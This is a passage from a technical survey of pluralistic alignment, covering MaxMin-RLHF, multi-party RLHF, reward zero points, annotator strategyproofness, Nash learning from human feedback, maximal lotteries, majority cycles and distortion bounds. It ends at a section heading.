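In each round of training, the algorithm estimates every group's score under the current policy, finds the lowest, and makes an ordinary reinforcement learning update using that group's reward model. If another group then has the lowest score, the next update uses that group's reward model instead.

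Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this on film reviews with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and two made-up groups. The majority, 80% of the data, preferred whichever text a sentiment classifier rated more positive, and the minority preferred whichever was shorter. With one pooled reward, the trained model wrote very positive but long-winded text. With the max-min objective, its text was positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so a short, positive review suited both groups. The experiment did not test what happens when helping one group hurts the other.

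A larger experiment used the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 simulate the annotators. It had three pairs of groups, P1 to P3, with 40 simulated users in each group, 30 for training and 10 for testing. Expectation-maximization assigned every user to the correct group by the fourth round. On the first pair, a single reward model trained on equal numbers from each group predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At a ratio of two to one, accuracy was 73% for the majority and 49% for the minority. At ten to one, accuracy for the minority was 42%, worse than guessing.

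The next table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model over the original Tulu2-7B. Group B is the minority in the bottom row.

| Training | P1: A, B | P2: A, B | P3: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

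The contrast with the bottom row is large, but the middle row is the fairer comparison because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its group rewards from evenly mixed users. Compared with the middle row, group B gains 8 points on P1 and only 2 or 3 on the other two pairs. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of that size are hard to distinguish from luck. Group A lost nothing in any of the three pairs, which is still encouraging.

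### Multi-party RLHF

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, assume that each comparison comes labelled with a party, which may be a person or a stakeholder group, and ask how much data is needed to find a policy with high welfare. They motivate the labels with three alternatives. Half the population values A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so a single reward model cannot tell the three apart and might settle on A, which gives half the people nothing. With the labels kept, both Nash and max-min welfare select the compromise B. (Utilitarian welfare is indifferent. So would the other two be between B and a coin toss between A and C, but this part of the theory considers only policies that always give the same response to a prompt.)

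Learning a separate reward for every party would take a lot of data. Zhong and colleagues reduce the amount by assuming that people differ along only a few dimensions. Party m's reward for a response with d known features φ is

r(m) = θ(m) · φ + C, with θ(m) = U α(m)

All parties share the matrix U, which has d rows and a small number r of columns. It picks out the combinations of features that matter to at least one party. The r numbers in α(m) measure how much party m cares about each combination. Fitting U and all the α's together uses every party's comparisons to find these combinations, while each party keeps its own reward.

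The second stage is pessimistic. Around each estimated θ(m), the method draws a confidence set of all the weights that the party's comparisons leave plausible. It scores a candidate policy by its welfare under the least favourable rewards in those sets, and selects the policy with the best such score. For Nash welfare, with V(m) standing for party m's average reward under the policy, the score is

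min over plausible rewards of (V(1) × V(2) × … × V(M))^(1/M)

Without this precaution, the policy would tend towards responses that look good only because few comparisons covered them and their estimated values happened to be too high.

If each of M parties supplies n comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ the welfare of the resulting policy falls short of the best achievable by at most a constant times

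C* × √( (r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n )

Here C* measures how poorly the data cover the responses that the best policy would give. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The bound divides the number of features d, usually the largest quantity, by the number of parties. With 1,000 features, three shared dimensions, 1,000 parties and δ = 0.05, the sum in the inner brackets is about 81. Estimating each party separately would make it about 1,000, so estimating them together cuts the data needed about twelvefold, ignoring constants. With 100 parties the sum is 638 and the saving is modest. Zhong and colleagues prove that no method can improve on C* × √(r/n) in the worst case, and their own bound is larger than this by a factor of √r.

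The same bound holds for utilitarian and max-min welfare, so the choice between them need not depend on how much data a developer has. Nash welfare also guarantees approximate efficiency, meaning that no other policy can raise one party's value by more than a small percentage without lowering another party's. But that percentage grows in proportion to the number of parties.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine responses per prompt. The method came closer to the best Nash welfare than separate estimation did at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Separate estimation improved with more data, but a pooled reward model did not catch up, even when every party had equal weight in the fit, because no single reward could describe all three clusters.

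### Rewards without a zero point

Both methods compare reward levels across people, but annotators' choices reveal only differences between rewards. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards can therefore change which group counts as worst off. Suppose group 1 values response x at 4 and y at 1, while group 2 values x at 0 and y at 2. Max-min picks y, because the worst-off group gets 1 under y and 0 under x. If we add 5 to both of group 2's values, group 2 would answer every comparison as before, but the worst-off group now gets 4 under x and 1 under y, so max-min picks x. The average reward is higher for x in both cases.

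Shirali and colleagues turn this into a general objection. They study rules that compute a response's collective reward from the rewards that different types of people assign to it. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average (possibly with a constant added) ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. This excludes max-min and Nash welfare. They recommend the plain average, since unequal weights would need a strong justification.

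MaxMin-RLHF, as Chakraborty and colleagues describe it, has no step that fixes the groups' zero points. Zhong and colleagues stipulate them through the constant C, and acknowledge that a different constant can lead to a different policy. For example, suppose one policy gives two parties values of 1 and 4, and another gives both 2.2. The Nash products are 4 and 4.84, so the equal policy wins. Adding 10 to every value makes the products 154 and 148.84, so the unequal policy wins. As the constant grows, ranking policies by Nash welfare becomes closer to ranking them by the utilitarian average, which gives no extra weight to the worse-off party.

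One way to avoid the problem is to measure what each group loses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) defines a group's regret as its reward under the policy best for that group minus its reward under the shared policy, and chooses the shared policy that makes the largest regret as small as possible. Adding a constant to a group's reward doesn't change its regret. In the example, group 2 loses two points under x and group 1 loses three under y, so the rule picks x wherever the zeros lie. The paper's algorithm, an extension of DPO, trains one policy per group, letting an annotator belong partly to several groups. It then trains a shared policy on everyone's comparisons while repeatedly shifting weight towards the groups with the most regret.

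Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on which other responses are available. Adding a response z that group 2 values at 6 and group 1 at −10 raises group 2's regret to 6 under x and 4 under y. Nobody would choose z for everyone, but the largest regret is now smaller under y, so adding z changes the winner from x to y. This is another failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Taking the average also relies on assumptions, because it requires measuring everyone's preferences in a common unit. The Bradley-Terry model provides one by treating consistency as strength of preference. Someone who picks the same kind of response 99% of the time counts as caring far more than someone who picks it 75% of the time, although the second person may just be careless.

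Even if utilities are perfectly comparable, people can reasonably reject max-min. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader. The first values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second has the reverse preference, and the third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium. Max-min nevertheless chooses medium, as Borda does, which Shirali and colleagues think promotes mediocrity. An egalitarian could reply that medium is the only length that gives everyone something. But max-min would still choose medium if the first two types made up 99% of readers, because it ignores group size. Its choice also depends on how the developer draws the groups. With two large groups, a small minority's preferences are lost within one of them, while with fifty groups a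 few eccentric annotators may determine the policy. A developer who mainly wants to prevent serious harm to a few people could set a floor under everyone's utility and maximise the average above it.

### What one person can gain by lying

Zhong and colleagues assume that people answer honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither method gives people a reason to be honest. In the paper's examples, each person answers enough comparisons for the method to learn the weights behind the answers exactly. A person lies by answering every comparison as someone with different weights would.

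There are two responses, a with features (½, ½) and b with features (¾, 0). Person 1 cares only about the first feature and person 2 only about the second. Utilitarian welfare picks a. But person 1 can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, by reporting the weights (1, −1):

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1, true weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Person 2, true weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
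| True average | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Person 1, reported weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average using the false report | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The policy switches to b, so person 1 gains ¼ and person 2 loses everything. Scaling each person's weights to the same length would not prevent this. The reported value of b would drop only to 0.53, and b's total would still exceed a's, 0.53 to 0.5.

The same lie works against max-min. Suppose person 2 has weights (½, ½), and so values a at ½ and b at ⅜. With honest reports, the worst-off person gets ½ under a and ⅜ under b, so the policy gives a. If person 1 reports (1, −1), their apparent utility under a falls to 0, and the policy gives b instead. Person 1 again gets ¾ instead of ½. If the policy may choose at random, it responds to the lie by giving b with probability 4/7, which still raises person 1's expected utility by 1/7. Because max-min maximizes the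 lowest reported utility, people can gain by exaggerating how bad the alternatives are for them.

These losses are moderate, but Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one liar makes a utilitarian version of Zhong and colleagues' method lose almost all the welfare it could achieve. Here is a version with 101 people and three features. Person 1 has a weight of 1 on the second feature, and the other 100 each have a weight of 0.01 on the first. Nobody cares about the third. Response a has almost exactly one unit of the first feature and nothing else. Response b has 0.01 units of the second feature and almost exactly one unit of the third. The amount of the third feature in b is slightly larger than the amount of the first in a.

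Response a is worth 0.01 to each of the 100 others and nothing to person 1, a total of about 1. Response b is worth 0.01 to person 1 and nothing to anybody else, so honest reports lead to a. If person 1 claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, then b appears to be worth slightly more than a is worth to all the others together, and b is chosen. Person 1 gains 0.01, while total welfare falls from about 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as an average but add up utilities in this proof. On the average scale, welfare falls from about 0.01 to 0.0001, so the absolute loss is much smaller in a large group. The share of welfare lost is 99% on either scale, and it approaches 100% as the liar's stake shrinks.

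The construction requires 100 people who barely care and a liar who uses the full range the method allows. Scaling everyone's weights to equal length would defeat it, but would also treat mild and strong preferences alike. The construction also requires a feature that varies between responses but matters to nobody, which is easy to imagine among the thousands of dimensions in a language model's internal representation. These weaknesses extend beyond the two methods, since Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best achievable welfare in the worst case.

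### What annotators have to supply

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that even millions of comparisons cannot reveal how preferences vary if each comes from a different anonymous person. Suppose half the population has weights w and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, −w. On every pair, the two halves' preferences cancel, and the data show an even split. A population that is indifferent about everything produces the same data. An egalitarian needs to tell these populations apart, because any response will do for indifferent people, but when people are opposed, the favourite of one half may be the worst outcome for the other.

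Forced choices add another uncertainty, because annotators who think two responses are equally good, or who would reject both, still have to pick one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether disagreement in such data reflects lasting differences between people, answers that annotators had no way to give, or both.

Pooled comparisons cannot reliably rank responses by average utility either. Halpern and colleagues point out that this holds even for two responses, unless choice probabilities rise linearly with the difference in reward. Suppose a third of people choose A 99% of the time, a reward gap of 4.6, and the rest choose B 74.5% of the time, a gap of 1.07. A and B each get half the choices overall, but A's average reward is higher by 0.82. If A and B were swapped, B's average reward would be higher by the same amount, and the overall split would still be even.

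Asking the same person again helps, up to a point. If each person compares A and B twice and answers independently each time, 37% choose A both times. The figure is also 37% with the letters swapped. Two answers show how much people differ, but not which side has the strong preferences. Three answers would reveal it, since 33% choose A all three times in the original population and 28% in the swapped one. (Real people would remember their earlier answer, so the questions would have to differ while testing the same taste.)

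Shirali and colleagues use two labels per person in this spirit. If Δ is the average reward gap between two responses, the share of people who choose the better one is roughly

σ(Δ) + ½ σ″(Δ) × (variance of the gap across people)

where σ is the logistic function and σ″ its second derivative. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. Pairs of labels from the same person make it possible to estimate the variance and put the term back, which brings the policy closer to the one that maximises average reward without recovering it exactly. Feedback on every comparison from every type of person would permit an exact method, but there is a catch. They prove that any loss function which trains the policy directly and finds the right answer has to discard the comparisons on which the types disagree. To use all the data, a developer must train separate reward models, as MaxMin-RLHF and multi-party RLHF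 do.

Assumptions about the population can partly replace richer data. In *The Sign Estimator*, El Gadarri, Aouad and Farias change the loss so that only the direction of each pooled preference matters, and show that this recovers the order of average utilities under mild assumptions. Some assumption is necessary because, in the population where a third of people have strong preferences, the pooled preference is evenly split even though the average utilities differ.

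A remedy that needs less data is to show each person three responses and ask for the best. Suppose the responses score 1, 0 and −1 on some feature, and half of people give that feature a weight of 3 while the other half give it −3. Every comparison of two responses then splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. When people choose among all three, each extreme response gets about 48% of the choices and the middle one less than 5%, whereas indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. Using an older result from econometrics, Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that one such choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences if rewards are linear in known features, the number of people grows without limit, and the sets of three vary enough.

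Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion for a different model, in which people's utilities for a fixed list of responses follow a joint normal distribution. Its correlations capture, for instance, that people who like one response tend to like another. For any such distribution, infinitely many others give the same results on every pair, but best-of-three choices determine it up to an overall shift and scale. The number of triples their estimator needs data on grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, not the cube.

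The unknown shift matters for egalitarian objectives. Three-way choices can reveal that a population is divided and along what lines, but max-min welfare still requires someone to decide what counts as zero for each person. Measuring regret instead avoids that decision.

The choice of questions also affects what can be learned about people's preferences. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, found that even when a single person answers without mistakes, comparisons drawn from a fixed distribution can be enough to predict further answers but not to determine the weights in that person's utility function. A learner that chooses each comparison itself can efficiently approximate the weights.

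### Choosing whom to ask

Human labels are expensive, so many developers now have an AI model predict what a given person would prefer. The predictions are less accurate for some people, who are then poorly represented even before a welfare function is applied. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies a welfare function to data collection. It defines a person's utility as the accuracy of the labels used for that person, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the AI's predictions. Comparisons that the person has answered count as having no error.

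Their method, welfare-aware preference acquisition, repeatedly picks the comparison whose true label would raise estimated welfare the most. With M comparisons per person, the gain from asking person i is approximately

(estimated error of the AI's label / M) × w(i) × (U(i) + ½)^(ρ − 1)

The weight w(i) lets the developer favour a chosen target group. U(i) is the person's current utility, and ρ sets how much priority goes to people with inaccurate labels. At ρ = 1, they get no priority. At ρ = −5, someone with a utility of 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as someone with 0.85. Since nobody knows the AI's errors in advance, three other models estimate them. Given these estimates, picking one comparison at a time finds the best possible set. The selection is complete before anyone answers, so people cannot get more questions by answering in a particular way.

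Ding and colleagues tested the method mainly on collections of invented personas with synthetic preferences, and revealed 20% of the true labels. On the African collection, average utility rose from 81.9% with no true labels to 90.4% when the method chose which comparisons to label, and to 85.5% when they were chosen at random. For the worst-represented tenth of personas, it rose from 77.1% to 87.5% with the method and to 81.8% with random choice.

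Favoring a target group conflicted with helping the worst-represented personas. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 points across the four main collections. The group received more than a third of the questions, and utility fell both on average and for the worst-represented tenth. Also setting ρ to −5 returned some of the questions to other personas. This raised the worst-represented tenth's utility by 1.2 to 1.5 points but lowered the target group's. Without a target group, the same change in ρ raised the worst-represented tenth's utility by less than 0.3 points.

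They then trained policies on the resulting labels with DPO and measured how well each policy predicted the personas' preferences. With 20% true labels, and with priority for both the target group and the poorly represented, the policies closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The best competing method closed 50% to 59%. In a small test, 13 people ranked written responses by how well they suited a persona. Responses from the new method had about the same average rank as those from a policy trained entirely on true labels, but came first less often (27% of the time against 38%).

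These policies see a description of the persona, so the tests measure how accurately a model represents different people but don't show how a single policy should treat them all. Deciding whose errors counted most also had little effect on the trained policy, and mattered less than finding the labels that the AI had got wrong. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings of the weight and ρ, utility for the personas seen in training varied by at most 0.13 points on any measure, while using the new method instead of picking comparisons at random gained at least 0.37 points.

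## Nash learning from human feedback: training against pairwise majorities

A reward model ranks all responses from best to worst, but majority preferences don't always form a ranking. Suppose one person ranks three responses a, b, c, a second ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three people prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. These majorities form a cycle, and no reward model can match all three, because a would have to score higher than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there are no ties and no cycles, some reward function agrees with every majority.

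Matching the size of each majority is harder. If 60% of people prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that 69% prefer a to c. If the true figure is 55%, no scores fit, even though the majorities form no cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the exact condition for scores to fit: the log odds must sum to zero around every loop of comparisons.

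Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, estimates how often people prefer one response to another, for any pair, instead of giving each response a score. It then trains the policy to win such comparisons against every other policy. Annotators supply the same comparisons as in RLHF, but the method aggregates them differently.

### Maximal lotteries

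Write M(y, z) for the margin by which people prefer y to z, which is P(y, z) − P(z, y). A lottery is a probability distribution over responses. A lottery p is maximal if, for every lottery q,

average of M(y, z) ≥ 0, with y drawn from p and z drawn from q

No other lottery beats it on average. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in the 1960s and credit Peter Fishburn with developing it. Other researchers have since rediscovered it under different names.

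The definition describes a game in which two players each name a response, and the first wins M(y, z) points from the second. In the three-person cycle, this game is rock-paper-scissors. A player who favors one response loses to an opponent who names the response that beats it, so the only safe strategy is to give each response probability 1/3. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every such game has a strategy that never loses on average. If both players use that strategy, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. For a fixed list of responses, a computer can find such a strategy quickly by linear programming.

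When three responses form a cycle with unequal margins, the maximal lottery gives each a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 23-person election where the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each produce a different winner, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven. The lottery therefore gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11, and C, the Borda winner, 1/11.

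If one response beats every other head to head, no mixing is necessary. In the earlier population, 60% rank the responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a. The Borda count, and hence standard RLHF, picks b. But 60% prefer a to b and 60% prefer a to c, so a is the Condorcet winner. Any lottery that sometimes gives b or c would lose on average to one that always gives a, so the maximal lottery always gives a. The number of versions of c that annotators see doesn't change this, although it decided the Borda result.

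This stability has limits. In the three-person cycle, a would win outright if a and b were the only responses, but adding c gives b as much probability as a, so the ordinary form of independence of irrelevant alternatives fails. (Brandl and Brandt showed in 2020 that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries, but their theorem does not require collective preferences to be transitive.) Exact copies of a response do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery however close they are. If a slim majority prefers a reworded version of the winning response to the original, the new version takes all of the original's probability, which is harmless when the two texts mean the same thing.

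### Training a policy by self-play

A language model can write too many responses to list, so developers have to approximate the equilibrium through training. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) starts with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This network can start as a language model asked which response is better, and then be trained on human comparisons. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its estimate for a pair does not depend on which other responses the annotators saw, whereas a reward model's scores do, as the Borda result implies.

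The policy then plays against an opponent. For each prompt, the policy writes one response and the opponent writes another. The preference model's estimate that the policy's response wins serves as the reward for reinforcement learning. As in RLHF, both players pay a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so the quantity the policy tries to maximise is

chance of beating the opponent − β × KL(policy, starting policy) + β × KL(opponent, starting policy)

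With this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

If the policy plays only against its current self, it may cycle. For example, a policy that mostly gives a may shift to c, which beats a, then to b, which beats c, and then back to a, which beats b. The average of all the policies along the way approaches the equilibrium, but the latest one may not, and keeping many copies of a large model takes a lot of storage. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead uses an opponent partway between the current policy and the starting policy. They prove that the latest policy then converges to the equilibrium, and that its KL divergence from the equilibrium after T rounds is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)). The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately, which is not true of a real language model.

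Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarizing online posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. The judge preferred the best version of Nash-MD to an RLHF model about 60% of the time. Pure self-play roughly tied with RLHF. A policy trained only to beat the starting policy did so 94% of the time but lost to RLHF 85% of the time, so learning to beat one fixed opponent did not work well as a substitute for learning the equilibrium. The researchers did not intend the experiment to show that their method is superior. The two approaches used different learned models, and the researchers had not tuned either approach carefully.

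Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that without the drift penalty, the solution of the Nash learning game is the maximal lottery from voting theory. Ties count as half a win for each side. Ordinary forced choices give the right result if indifferent annotators choose at random and developers shuffle the order in which responses appear.

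They then trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. One population was the 60/40 example, with blue, red and green in place of a, b and c. The model trained with RLHF almost always answered red, while the one trained with a self-play method almost always answered blue, the majority's choice. When they removed green, the RLHF model switched to blue and the self-play model still answered blue. On the three-person cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas the RLHF model settled on green by chance in training. The experiment confirms that the training does what the theory predicts when there are three one-word answers, but it doesn't show how well self-play finds an equilibrium among millions of possible paragraphs.

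### How common majority cycles are

If cycles are rare, Nash learning will usually give a single response, and the argument for using it depends on situations like the 60/40 example. No one seems to have published a count of majority cycles among human judgments of responses to the same prompt. Most datasets have too few labels for each pair of responses to detect a cycle.

The theory predicts many cycles. Liu and colleagues study a model in which each annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing a response at random, with more appealing responses more likely to come first. With a fixed number of annotators, three or more, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses n grows. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three annotators, and almost in proportion to 1/n with a large odd number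 of annotators. If instead the list of responses is fixed and one is more appealing than the rest, adding annotators makes that response the Condorcet winner with near certainty. A cycle among poor responses has no effect if some better response beats them all.

Elections suggest that cycles at the top are uncommon when there are few options. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, but in only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free voting website. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examines a collection of real-world rankings, of which 86% have a strict Condorcet winner and another 8% have an option that ties with at least one other but loses to none. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to some other, so there is a cycle. That share is 35% for rankings of cities. Possible answers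 to an open-ended prompt are probably more like the cities than like the candidates in a mayoral race, although this is a guess.

Some evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Among the models that *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) selected, GPT-4 beat every other model, making it the Condorcet winner. Xing nevertheless found that the votes contain a cyclic component too large to be sampling noise, which no single score per model can represent. This component does not necessarily mean that majorities form cycles. The votes also compare models across many prompts rather than responses to one prompt.

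Xing also offers an explanation that doesn't involve conflicting values. Annotators notice some differences easily and miss others. Suppose a is better than b, and b is better than c, but a's advantage is subtle. People might choose a over b 55% of the time, a over c 55% of the time, and b over c 80% of the time. Every majority is right, but RLHF ranks b first because b has the best average win rate, while Nash learning chooses a. If annotators are drawn to something irrelevant, such as length, the majorities may be wrong, and Nash learning will follow them.

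A preference model can also introduce cycles that are not in people's preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, tested AI judges on sets of three answers. GPT-4o gave circular verdicts 4.7% of the time, Llama-4 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 15.3%. A developer who builds the preference model from such a judge may get a policy that randomises because the judge is inconsistent.

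### Distortion

A policy can win every majority vote and still have low average utility, because a vote counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. They measure the loss in average utility by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average to the average a method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

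If people always chose the response they liked better, their choices would contain no trace of how much better they liked it. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry formula:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−κ(u(x) − u(y)))

κ, which they write as β, measures how sharply choices follow utilities. A person comparing a response worth 1 with a response worth 0 picks the better one 90% of the time at κ = 2.2 and 99% of the time at κ = 4.6. When two responses are worth nearly the same, choices split almost evenly, so the size of a majority now carries some information about how strongly people prefer one response.

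In the 60/40 example, suppose the larger group values response a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, while the smaller group values b at 1, c at 0.5 and a at 0. The average utility is 0.94 for b and 0.6 for a. If everyone always picks their preferred response, Nash learning gives a. At κ = 4.6, the larger group picks a over b only 61% of the time, while the smaller group picks b 99% of the time. Response b then wins 63% of the comparisons, so Nash learning gives b. The method's welfare guarantee relies on annotators choosing inconsistently when their preference is slight, and would no longer apply if they always chose the response they preferred.

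Even with such choices, strong preferences count for less than they should, because the logistic curve flattens out. At κ = 4.6, a utility gap of 1 moves a person's choice probability only about 4.3 times as far from one half as a gap of 0.1, although the gap is ten times as large. Gölz and colleagues use this to show that no method can be perfect. In a version of their construction, about 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 81% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. At κ = 4.6, choices between any two responses then split evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.19 and the rest have 0.08, but if each person answers only one comparison, the data can't identify the special response. With a long list of responses, any method will almost always miss it and get less than half the available utility.

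By making the 81% care even less, they obtain a lower bound for every method that gets one comparison from each person:

distortion ≥ (κ/2) × (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ)

This is close to κ/2 when κ is large. If each person answers several comparisons, a method might find the special response from patterns in individual answers. The bound still applies to any method that does not favour a response that loses to all others, including RLHF and Nash learning.

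Nash learning achieves this bound exactly, and the proof is short. Let L = 1/4, the slope of the logistic curve at its steepest, and let ℓ be its average slope between 0 and κ. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the chance of preferring the response worth u is at most ½ + κ(Lu − ℓv). The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Averaging over people and responses therefore gives

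0 ≤ L × (average utility of the Nash policy) − ℓ × (best average utility)

So the distortion is at most L/ℓ, which equals the lower bound. The argument works because the Nash policy does not lose to any other policy, including the best one.

For standard RLHF without a drift penalty, Gölz and colleagues have to use the inequality twice, once to compare the Borda winner with a typical response and once to compare a typical response with the best one, which squares the factor. They also show that for large κ the distortion can be at least about κ, twice that of Nash learning. The exact distortion is unknown.

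| Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | κ | Nash learning | RLHF without drift penalty, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

With the drift penalty, the comparison is with the best policy that stays equally close to the starting policy, and the gap becomes much wider. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee for any starting policy and penalty strength, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in κ.

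To see why, take κ = 4.6 and three responses, a, b and c. Of the population, 96% value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 4% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data involve c, but the starting policy almost never gives c and chooses about equally between a and b. The penalty keeps c rare, so training can only shift probability between a and b. The reward model scores both by how often they beat c, which is 4.6% of the time for a and 4.9% for b, because the 4% strongly prefer b. RLHF therefore moves towards b, which has an average utility of 0.04, and away from a, which has 0.21. In a direct comparison people would choose a 70% of the time, so Nash learning moves towards a. In a similar case with κ = 6.9 and a minority of 0.4%, the response RLHF favours has 1/36 of the average utility of the alternative.

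This requires comparisons of responses that differ greatly from what the starting policy writes, as might happen when a developer reuses data collected for another model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the starting policy. They show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, for any κ, if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. All these results also apply to DPO. They describe worst cases and assume that careful and careless people have the same κ.

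### Guarantees for separate groups

A policy that does well on average across the population can still do badly on average within a group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to groups by letting the policy treat users differently. Their method assumes the system knows which of several listed groups each user belongs to, for instance from account settings.

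If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately in each. This fails when they overlap, because someone in two groups can receive only one policy. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group could require 2^K policies for K groups, with very little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues instead maintain one lottery per group. When a user arrives, they combine the lotteries of that user's groups, ask the user for one comparison, and update those lotteries based on the answer. No fixed lottery beats the resulting policy by much on average within any group. By the same argument as before, every group's distortion approaches the bound that Nash learning achieves for the whole population.

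The error for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of its members who have answered, and depends only logarithmically on the number of groups. The error also depends on how the method chooses which responses to compare. With ten responses, drawing random pairs takes about five times as many comparisons as pairing a response from the current policy with a random alternative.

The guarantee is much better when a group's members agree. If nearly all of them share a favourite response and the drift limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

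Like any form of personalization, the method helps less when people care what the system tells others. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the method cannot improve on the population-wide bound if group membership does not help predict preferences.

### What people can gain by misreporting

In the 60/40 example, no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. The majority already gets its first choice, whereas under the Borda count it could gain by lying. The minority can't change the result, because a response that more than half of people rank first wins regardless of what the others report.

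When majority preferences form a cycle, however, a person can gain by misreporting their ranking. Suppose the three people who rank a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b each always pick the response they like better. With honest reports, each response has probability 1/3. If person 1 values a, b and c at 1, 0.9 and 0, their expected utility is 0.63. If person 1 instead reports b, a, c, two of the three rank b first, so b wins outright and person 1 gets 0.9. Person 2 also gains, since b is their favourite, and person 3 is left with their last choice. With c valued at 0, lying helps person 1 whenever they value b more than half as much as a. Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance implies that some such case must exist, since maximal lotteries are not random dictatorships.

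In a cycle, one person's report matters less as the pool grows, but it always has some effect. Suppose each person is replaced by 100 people with the same preferences. The probability of c is proportional to a's margin over b, so each member of the first group who falsely ranks b above a makes c, their least favourite, slightly less likely. One liar lowers c's probability from 33.3% to 32.9%. If 49 of the 100 lie, c drops to 1% and the group's expected utility rises to 0.94. If all 100 lie, b wins outright and they get only 0.9, so the group does best when just under half of it lies. When there is a Condorcet winner with comfortable margins, one person's report changes nothing.

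Annotators could exploit this only if they knew that a cycle exists and where they stand in it, and each would gain very little.

### Majorities that take everything

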